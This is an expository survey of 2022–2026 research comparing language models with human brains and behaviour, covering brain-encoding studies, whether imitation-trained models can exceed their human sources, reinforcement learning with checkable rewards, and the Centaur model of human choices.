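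Merlin and Toneva then used more than 200 datasets to test how much information about language remained in the models' representations. The models that had become less like the brain did worse than the controls, especially on meaning and grammar, although they still predicted words about as well. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it just missed statistical significance on *Harry Potter* and was inconsistent on the radio stories.

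Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model must resemble the brain to do well at language. A more modest reading is that resemblance to the brain and performance at language depend on some of the same information. If a brain region responds to the meanings of words, removing information about meaning from a model can leave it unable to predict that region's activity, and the model will also do worse on tests of meaning. This would be true even if the model and the brain used that information in quite different ways.

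### One story in three languages

If models and brains shared a general way of processing language, a model's training language might not matter much. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, tested this with fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They compared two models with the same design and the same number of weights. LLaMA-2-7B had learned mostly from English, while Chinese was the main language in Baichuan2-7B's training data. These are their normalised brain scores:

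| Model | English listeners | Mandarin listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Each model matched speakers of its main training language best, so the resemblance depends heavily on what a model has learned and not only on its design. The researchers also tried to measure how the score depends on the grammatical distance between languages, but the study can't establish this with only three languages, each recorded at a different institution.

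Models trained on computer code give a similar result. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports that English-trained models had higher brain scores than code-trained ones at almost every layer on two sets of recordings. The code-trained models scored little better than models with random weights. On a third set, the electrode recordings from patients reading single sentences, neither kind scored significantly better than models with random weights. The study attributes the advantage of English to how the training text organises a model's representations, not to a mechanism shared with people.

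Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined the claim of shared computation more directly in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, using the same recordings of *The Little Prince*. They divided the brain into 416 regions and held out one ten-minute run at a time. Their main model, a 12-layer multilingual version of BERT, predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, so the basic resemblance is not limited to English.

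They then checked several predictions that should hold if the model and the brain worked in similar ways. Early layers should best match regions that process sound, and later layers those that process meaning. Most pairs of layers matched most regions equally well. Each region's best layer in one language had little relation to its best layer in another, even though the layers' representations changed steadily with depth. GPT-2 gave much the same result. A larger model, Mistral, showed bigger differences between layers, but still no simple progression from sound to meaning.

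Across the whole brain, static word vectors from a program called FastText did at least as well as BERT, although BERT's representations take context into account and so should have done better. A fairer comparison is between BERT's last layer and its input layer, which contains no context. The last layer explained some variance that the input layer did not in 46 of the 416 regions, and the reverse was true in none. Context therefore helps, but the regions where it helped were not consistently those that neuroscientists associate with understanding a story.

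Finally, the layers from which BERT predicts words best did not have the highest brain scores, though they should have if prediction explained the resemblance. Yang and colleagues think it more likely that models and brains hold similar information about words, and that this information persists from layer to layer while other things change. Both could have learned it from the regularities of language without using the same computations.

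These results seem to contradict those of Raugel and colleagues, but differences in method could explain the contradiction. An fMRI image covers two seconds and reflects blood flow that changes even more slowly, whereas the order in the MEG study unfolded within about a second. Yang and colleagues also gave their models only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, while Raugel and colleagues found that the order became clearer with more context. BERT uses later words as well as earlier ones, and models of this kind showed a weaker order in the MEG study. So the fMRI study is evidence against a simple match between layers and brain regions, but it doesn't rule out a match in timing.

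The choice of analysis also strongly affected the scores. Guo and colleagues reported raw correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, while Yang and colleagues reported an average of no more than 0.038 for any large brain network. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues used only tissue that responds to language, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged over large regions of the whole brain.

### Who did what to whom

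"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. A model that represented only the words, and not their order, would represent both sentences identically. It might still get a good brain score on ordinary stories, because such pairs are rare in them.

James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki designed an experiment to address this problem and published it as a preprint in 2025 and later in the journal *eLife*. They scanned the brains of 30 people reading 108 sentences written to separate the meanings of the words from the way the sentence combines them. They then measured how similar the sentences were to one another in the brain scans and compared this with the similarities in various models. Transformers matched the brain better than models that ignored word order, but worse than models designed to represent explicitly who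 did what to whom.

Raugel and colleagues cite this work as a sign that brains and language models may represent such roles in fundamentally different ways. But the result doesn't show that language models lack the information, since they can usually answer questions about who chased whom. Changing the roles may alter a model's representation much less than changing the words does, and a measure of overall similarity gives little weight to small differences. Changing the roles seems to have a larger effect in the brain.

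### Nastase and Murphy on a shared mechanism

Nastase and colleagues accept that a good encoding model does not by itself show that the brain uses the same architecture or algorithm as a language model. They argue only that both have arrived at the same format for representing language, which they call a population code. In a population code, a pattern of activity across many units carries the information, and no single unit stands for a word or a rule. On this view, grammar and meaning are different relationships within one space of patterns.

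They contrast this with the view, long dominant in linguistics, that people understand sentences by applying rules to symbols. On their account, someone who says "the keys to the cabinet were missing" is relying on many conventions absorbed from experience, not consulting a rule about plural subjects. They also point out that no system based on linguists' rules has come close to handling everyday conversation.

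In one study, researchers used electrodes in patients' brains to record activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation. They compared the recordings with the internal representations of Whisper, a program that turns speech into text. Whisper's representations of sound best matched areas involved in hearing and speaking, and its representations of words best matched higher-level language areas. Both predicted brain activity much better than symbolic labels such as "noun" or the name of a speech sound did.

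This comparison is a little unfair to theories based on symbols. A label such as "noun" leaves out most of what a person knows about a word, while a language model's representation of the word includes its meaning, grammar and context. Theories of grammar also propose operations on symbols, which a list of labels doesn't test.

The neuroscientist Elliot Murphy disputes that matching representations can identify a shared mechanism. In Murphy's theory, rhythms of electrical activity coordinate the distinct operations that the brain uses to build phrases. A brain that worked this way would still need to represent the meanings and grammatical properties of words, probably in patterns across many neurons. A language model could predict those patterns without performing any of the operations, just as one adding box's final state could predict the other's.

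Nastase and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and deny that a language model is merely a new way of implementing symbolic rules. They argue that language models differ from symbolic rule systems at all three of Marr's levels, since they have a different goal (predicting text instead of finding a grammar) and a different procedure (gradual changes to patterns instead of operations on symbols). That may be right about the models, but extending the argument to the brain requires evidence about what the brain does with its patterns. Population codes are too common to provide that evidence. Nastase and colleagues describe them as nearly ubiquitous in neuroscience, including in vision and movement.

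*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) identifies a further difficulty, which is that neuroscientists have no known order of brain stages to compare a language model's layers with, and no agreed standard for a successful match. In vision research, they already knew the order of the visual cortex's main stages, so they could check whether a network's layers matched them.

More detailed encoding models can at least show which information produces a match between a language model and brain recordings. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) replaces a model's thousands of mixed signals with small sets of features that people can interpret. These features predicted responses in the brain's language network and separated the difficulty of a sentence from its content. Some regions were more sensitive to difficulty and others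 to content.

Experiments that use a model to change brain activity test it more strongly than those that only predict activity. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used an encoding model based on GPT2-XL to choose sentences that should strongly excite or suppress the language network. The sentences had the intended effects in people whose data had not been used to fit the model. Unusual sentences tended to produce stronger responses. The experiment shows that the model captured something that controls how hard the network works, but many different mechanisms would have to work harder on an unusual sentence.

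## Whether a model trained on human writing can exceed its authors, 2022 to 2026

AlphaGo Zero surpassed people without seeing a single human game, but language models begin by learning from human writing. Many people have concluded that such models can't do better than the writers. The argument goes:

1. Training pushes a language model towards writing what people would write.
2. A model that did this perfectly would write just as people do, mistakes included.
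3. So its work can't be better than theirs.

If the argument that a model can't exceed the people whose writing it was trained on is sound, the limit comes from the training data and applies only to models that learn purely by imitation. Anyone making the argument also has to specify whether the limit is the average writer, the best writer or all writers together.

### Predicting text and writing it

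Yudkowsky (2023) replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text is harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that has read only the product, 8,633, has to factorise it to predict what comes next. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a paper only have to report what they measured, but a model has to predict how the experiment turned out. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because predicting which wrong date someone will misremember takes detailed knowledge of that person.

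A model exactly as capable as the writers could therefore still reduce its training penalty by becoming more capable. In comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he was answering the claim that "that process can't make them get any smarter than the text they're imitating".

Other commenters objected that a model may never learn a task even if its training rewards it. Nobody expects a language model to factorise the very large numbers used in encryption, for example. One also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text is harder than "being an actual human", arguing that brains predict what their senses will detect and could always do so better. Both objections are reasonable, and they show that training might stop short of superhuman ability. But they don't restore the original argument, because they give no reason to expect it to stop at human ability.

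Another commenter cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that a long output should drift into nonsense, because a model writes one token at a time and each mistake takes the text further from its training data. In the commenter's example, ChatGPT is analyzing a chess game, writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, and continues as if it had. Someone replied that people make mistakes like this too, but then notice and fix them. The drift is therefore a serious problem only for a model that can't correct itself.

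Even if Yudkowsky is right, a model could be better than people at prediction and still write no better than they do, unless its developers find a way to get better work out of it. He compares the model to an actress who knows the person she is playing well enough to guess which errors they will make. She may be far more capable than that person, but her performance still contains the errors.

### People guessing the next token

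Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested people on next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on. Sixty people read random passages from web pages, guessing each token before they saw it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million weights, did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help people much. Seven of them made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%.

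Some of the difference came from the format, because people don't normally think in tokens. The gap was considerably smaller when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. But Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an experiment by Goldstein's team in which 50 people together predicted 28% of the words in a podcast, while GPT-2 predicted 36%.

A model's training penalty depends on the probabilities it gives, not just on its top guess, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment. They showed 54 people a passage and two candidates for the next token, one from the original text and one from a small version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. From the answers, they estimated that people would have a higher penalty on the model's task than a GPT-2 with 117 million weights. This is weaker evidence than the guessing game because some participants found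 the scoring hard to understand, and people who predict text well may still be bad at stating probabilities.

GPT-2 predicted text better than people, even though it wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Obscure knowledge, such as how common a rare surname is, also helps with prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still plan poorly. The experiments therefore show that models passed the human level at predicting text, the task they were trained on, but not that a model can write a better essay than a person.

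*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) gives two reasons why human performance is not an upper bound for these models, and later experiments have tested both. The models learn from far more text than anyone could read, so they have more information to memorise and perhaps combine. Developers also often train them with reinforcement learning, which can reward good answers that nobody has demonstrated.

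### Chess models that outplayed the players they imitated

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the imitation argument into mathematics. They define transcendence as a case where a model trained on the choices of several experts gets a higher average reward than any of them:

R(model) > max(R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ)

Here R₁ to Rₖ are the experts' average rewards on the same test. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example, a perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the experts do on average. Its reward is then the average of theirs:

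R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

If three advisers are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that copies each of them equally often is right 60% of the time. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so under these assumptions the argument that a model can't outperform the people it imitates is correct, and the model's limit is even lower than the best adviser's accuracy.

But the software that picks each token can first adjust the model's probabilities, using a setting called temperature, usually written T. In the standard method, it raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.1, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% become 98.3% and 1.7%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the most probable answer approaches 100%.

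Choosing the model's most probable answer works like a majority vote because the probability of each answer reflects how many of the experts would give it. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such advisers, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that copied a randomly chosen adviser would still be right only 60% of the time.

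The vote helps only if the errors differ. If 70 of the 101 advisers learned the same mistake from the same textbook, the majority will repeat it. Lowering the temperature then makes the model less accurate, because it stops occasionally giving the minority's correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small transformers, with 50 million weights each, on games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games between players below a certain rating. The models were trained to predict the next character in the text of the moves, with no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. The researchers then rated the models by having them play 300 games each against the chess program Stockfish at three of its weaker levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

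| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,450 to 1,500 |
| 1,300 | About 1,500 |
| 1,500 | Not above 1,500 |

The first model was rated at least 450 points above the best players it had learned from, which corresponds to expected odds of about 13 to 1. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly choose sensible moves but occasionally blunder, each in their own way.

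Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its training games were less varied. They think a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that players rated 1,500 differ from those rated 2,000 in more than their error rate. Stronger players did choose more similar moves in positions that occurred often, but the researchers could not compare moves in rarer positions, which make up most of the middle of the game.

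The ratings are also indirect. None of the models played people, and the researchers had calibrated Stockfish's levels against programs that imitate people. KataGo's losses to weak adversaries are a reason for caution, though an indirect comparison of this kind is unlikely to be wrong by 450 points. The models still played far below master level, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

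### Three ways to exceed the training data

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two further ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They trained language models on paragraphs by simulated writers about an invented world, so they knew which facts each writer had right.

The voting effect in the chess experiment is called skill denoising. In one test, 100 simulated writers each knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. For a typical question, about 20 writers gave the right answer and the other 80 gave scattered wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20%.

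Skill selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. A chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law because cryptographers and lawyers wrote much of the text on their own subjects. In the experiment, each writer knew as little as 1% of the facts overall but was more reliable on some subjects than others. With enough writers who kept closely to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Skill selection can overcome a shared mistake if the experts write more about the subject than the people who are mistaken. Bowman's point about the amount of text also applies here, since no single person could read all of these specialists.

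Skill generalisation means combining facts that no single writer knew together. Suppose one writer knows who composed a song, and another knows where that composer was born. A model that learned from both might be able to name the birthplace of the song's composer, although neither writer could. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on up to 80,000 examples of such two-step facts, each within one writer's knowledge, then tested it on combinations of facts known to different writers. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words often occur together. Varying the phrasing in the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%.

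All these methods start from knowledge already in the text. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", which means acquiring an ability that none of the writers had. But a model that combined existing knowledge well enough to match the best specialist in every field would still outperform any individual overall, even if it never outperformed a specialist in their own field. Combining the right published facts may also be enough to solve some research problems.

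### Strong models with weak teachers

In 2023 a team at OpenAI asked a related question, which was whether people could supervise a model more capable than they are. Since no such general model existed, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, substituted a weak model for the people. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, mistakes included, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models GPT-4 recovered:

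recovered share = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the recovered share is 15 of the 30 points, or half. Half was the typical result on 22 sets of language questions. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a training objective that encouraged confident answers. The method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer.

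The student did better than its teacher because it already had most of the relevant ability, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. The experiment shows that a model need not copy the mistakes in the last examples it learns from. It doesn't show a model exceeding people, because GPT-4 had gained its ability from human writing, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. They warned that future models might imitate human errors better than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's, which would make the method less effective with human teachers.

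### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Bowman's second reason, reinforcement learning, has become more important since 2023. At that time, developers mostly used it with human ratings. This can train a model to write better answers than the raters could, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. But raters may reject a better answer that they don't understand.

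For some tasks, a program can check the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists signals such as a correct answer, the share of software tests passed, a valid proof or a score in a simulator. It gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models between 2024 and 2026. A common version of the method works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each with its own written reasoning.
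2. A checking program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training software compares each reward r with the group's average, r̄, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. The result is the attempt's advantage, A = (r − r̄) / σ.
4. It then changes the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

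If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. The model therefore becomes more likely to reason as it did in the two correct attempts.

This training method doesn't require anyone to show the model how to solve a problem. Someone has to supply the answer to a competition question, but a program that checks proofs doesn't need one. In this respect it resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, where the rules of Go determined the winner. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the method directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that useful habits of reasoning then appeared without anyone programming them. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these included the model's reflection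 on its own work.

The method depends on answers that can be checked. *SARL* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck in domains where the right answer is ambiguous. There, developers still depend largely on human examples and judgement.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this training makes existing abilities more reliable but adds no new ones. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to 1,024 attempts at a problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. These are their results for a model with 7 billion weights on the mathematics problems it practised on:

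| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The trained model did far better than the original with one attempt but slightly worse with 256. To see how both can happen, suppose the original model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Within 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. Now suppose training raises its success rate on A to 90% but reduces it on B to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but it can no longer solve B in any number of attempts.

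Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in computer programming and in problems with pictures. They read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found correct reasoning for 24 of them, so it wasn't merely guessing. The original model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. In contrast, a model trained to copy a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that it previously couldn't.

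They suggest an explanation for the contrast with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving from random play. A language model can write vastly more sequences of tokens than there are moves in Go, and nearly all of them are nonsense. The model needs its earlier training to find any correct solutions, but that training also keeps it close to the kinds of solution it already produces. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward and advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

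Later experiments tried to overcome this. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles about building a factory to sort robots, written in a programming notation that the researchers had invented. Before this training, a model with 4 billion weights never fully solved one of these puzzles in 128 attempts. Ordinary training with all-or-nothing rewards failed, as expected. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles it hadn't practised.

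This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, since the notation was new and the original model failed every time. In separate tests with simulations of bouncing balls, training carried over to harder versions and to combinations of familiar problems, but mostly not to problems that required a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues agree that in easier conditions the training mainly sharpens what a model can already do.

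*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that much longer training uncovered strategies that the original models didn't find even with extensive sampling. But after thousands of steps the model stopped improving or even got worse, according to NVIDIA's account of the follow-up work, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*. NVIDIA's researchers then tried giving the model more attempts at each problem.

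Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of the trained model's ability, then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability presumably came from the stronger model, so this result is less relevant to whether a model can make discoveries by itself.

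*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) falls between the two sides. It examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught the model to set out its answers properly, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. However, school-level problems are a poor test for new abilities, because the original model could already solve nearly all of them with enough attempts.

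The results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the model ever receives a useful reward. Training makes success more frequent when the model already succeeds occasionally, but a model that never succeeds needs partial credit, examples or easier problems first. Yue and colleagues themselves expected that better exploration and longer training might change the result.

The dispute also matters less to the question of a human limit than it may seem, because these experiments compared trained models with their earlier versions, not with people. Even if reinforcement learning only sharpened existing abilities, the limit would be the original model's range, which is not the same as the human range. If one attempt in 10,000 contains a valid proof that no one has found, a checking program can pick it out, and training can make the model more likely to reason that way again. The new theorems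 of 2025 and 2026 test more directly whether this happens.

### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that human data can make a model competent at many things but can't contain discoveries that people have yet to make. In their view, future systems should learn mostly by acting in an environment over long periods and observing what happens.

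Silver and Sutton also wanted rewards to come from the results of an action instead of from a person's opinion of it beforehand. For example, a person can judge a cake better by eating it than by reading the recipe. If the reward depends on a rater's opinion beforehand, the system isn't rewarded for pursuing good ideas that the rater underestimates. Silver and Sutton considered this a limit on performance, which would remain even if the system stopped imitating human examples.

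Yue and colleagues mention the essay when discussing how to overcome the limits they found. In the training they studied, a model submitted one answer and received one reward. An agent that could act, see the result and revise its approach would encounter situations its training text doesn't describe.

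## Whether models behave and learn like people, 2023 to 2026

Besides using brain recordings, researchers can compare what models and people choose, which mistakes they make and how quickly they learn.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind builds thoughts out of symbols, because the same parts and the same rule produce both. But a network might have a unit that stands for one sentence and none for the other. Someone could design a network that always handles both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought such a network would just be the hardware for a symbol system.

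In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues listed human abilities that they thought neural networks still lacked: grasping early in life how objects move and what others want, building new ideas from familiar parts, looking for causes, and getting better at learning. One of their examples was the Atari game Frostbite. A DeepMind network practised it for the equivalent of 924 hours but scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for about two.

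Lake and Baroni (2023) tested Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They taught 25 people a tiny language whose words stand for coloured circles. "Dax" is a red circle, "lug" is a blue one, and "dax fep" is three red ones. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, then red. After studying 14 examples, people translated new phrases exactly right 80.7% of the time.

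The researchers then trained a transformer with only 1.4 million weights on 100,000 invented languages, each with its own rules. In each one, the network saw some examples and had to translate new phrases. They then fixed its weights and tested it on the language that people had learned, which was not among the 100,000. Its translations were exactly right 82.4% of the time.

So an ordinary network can be about as systematic as a person on this task. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted to know why people are systematic, and the network's ability came from training designed to produce it. The network made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training answers at about the human rate. Networks trained in a similar way failed completely on standard tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than those in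 training.

### Centaur and its 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict human behaviour across much of psychology with one model. They rewrote 160 experiments as plain text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In many of the experiments, people chose repeatedly between slot machines and learned which paid best.

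The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights. They left those weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, which they trained only on the participants' choices.

They trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, then on experiments it had not seen. The scores below are penalties of the kind used to train language models, so lower is better. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular kinds of task.

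| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with flying carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, Centaur gave a typical probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

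Centaur's results on new experiments are less impressive than they look. The cognitive model did little better than chance with three slot machines, where giving each machine equal probability has a penalty of 1.10, but the researchers had fitted it to an experiment with two. Psychologists also usually fit such models to each participant separately, which was impossible here because the test participants were new. The logic questions were modelled on a law school entrance exam. If they had the exam's usual five options, giving each option equal probability would have produced a penalty of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's.

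Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the text. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another test, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's moves with only 35%. People had also been better at predicting other people than the artificial player. The extra training also made Llama's representations better at predicting brain recordings.

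### Where Centaur departs from people

Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where people have obvious limits. It could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, according to a *Science* news story that Kritik Bakis republished as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). It also gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. Bowers and his colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human thought.

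A model can also predict people's choices well without being able to choose as a person would. Suppose someone picks the left-hand slot machine 54 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks the right-hand one 46 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a program that plays by this rule never switches machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar problem in Centaur. They had it play a game in which the better of two machines changed after 50 turns. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played alone it adapted less well, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison was with choices generated by a simple learning formula, so this test doesn't show how far Centaur was from people. But on a card-sorting test outside its training, it made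 many more errors than people did, both keeping old rules and abandoning correct ones.

The two teams disagree about how Centaur explores in the game where it earned as much as people. People explore more in this game when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have more time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show this difference, while Binz and colleagues reported a human-like level of exploration. The teams used different measures. Centaur could earn a human-like total while exploring at the wrong times, so a matching score does not show that it plays as people do.

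Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses its instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and replaced the instructions with one to always answer J. On all four, Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the cognitive models did. On two of them, it did so even when they deleted everything except the keys people had pressed. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. But its predictions were better with the full text, so it must also use some of the other information.

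The order to answer J is a questionable test of understanding. The text still included the participants' earlier choices, which showed they weren't following the order, so a good predictor should have ignored it too. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the study shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the wider research programme.

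In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur reads a story about someone taking part in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part itself. They therefore count all 160 experiments as a single task for Centaur. But this count depends on how broadly one describes a task. A person in a laboratory could also be described as doing a single task, turning sights and sounds into movements. Whether Centaur uses different procedures for a memory test and a gambling game depends on what happens inside it.

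### Predicting choices and explaining them

Even a model that predicts human behaviour perfectly might not explain it. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but has a completely different mechanism. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest told The New York Times (2025) that prediction was "a red herring" here, because the researchers had not built Centaur from a theory of cognition. Marcel Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory, but hoped it could serve as a benchmark for new ones.

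Orr's group had objected more specifically in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that a theory of memory should rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. Centaur could probably learn to predict such behaviour if trained on suitable data. Its difficulty with the artificial player shows that its present training favours human behaviour, but does not show that its design does.

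Binz and colleagues' best answer is an example of how Centaur can help people to find explanations. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts approved of them. Some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what participants were doing. It suggested that they counted approvals and used the most reliable expert to break ties.
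2. The researchers turned this into a formula. It predicted choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but worse than Centaur.
3. They looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved of it.
4. They changed the formula so that it always combined the number of approvals with the experts' reliability.

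The new formula fitted the choices about as well as Centaur. On a measure where lower is better, the new formula scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the old formula 181.7. The new formula is also simple enough for a person to understand. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Binz and colleagues have since used Centaur to improve interpretable models through repeated rounds of this kind. Centaur helped here by showing which choices were predictable, and it could do that without working like a mind.

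### Human mistakes and other mistakes

Language models share some human biases. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that models, like people, were more likely to accept a logical argument as valid when its conclusion was believable. This could mean that models and people reason alike, or that the models learned the bias from human writing.

Some human biases disappear from language models as the models improve. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that language models made more of these intuitive mistakes as they grew larger, but that the models behind ChatGPT mostly answered correctly, which made them less like people.

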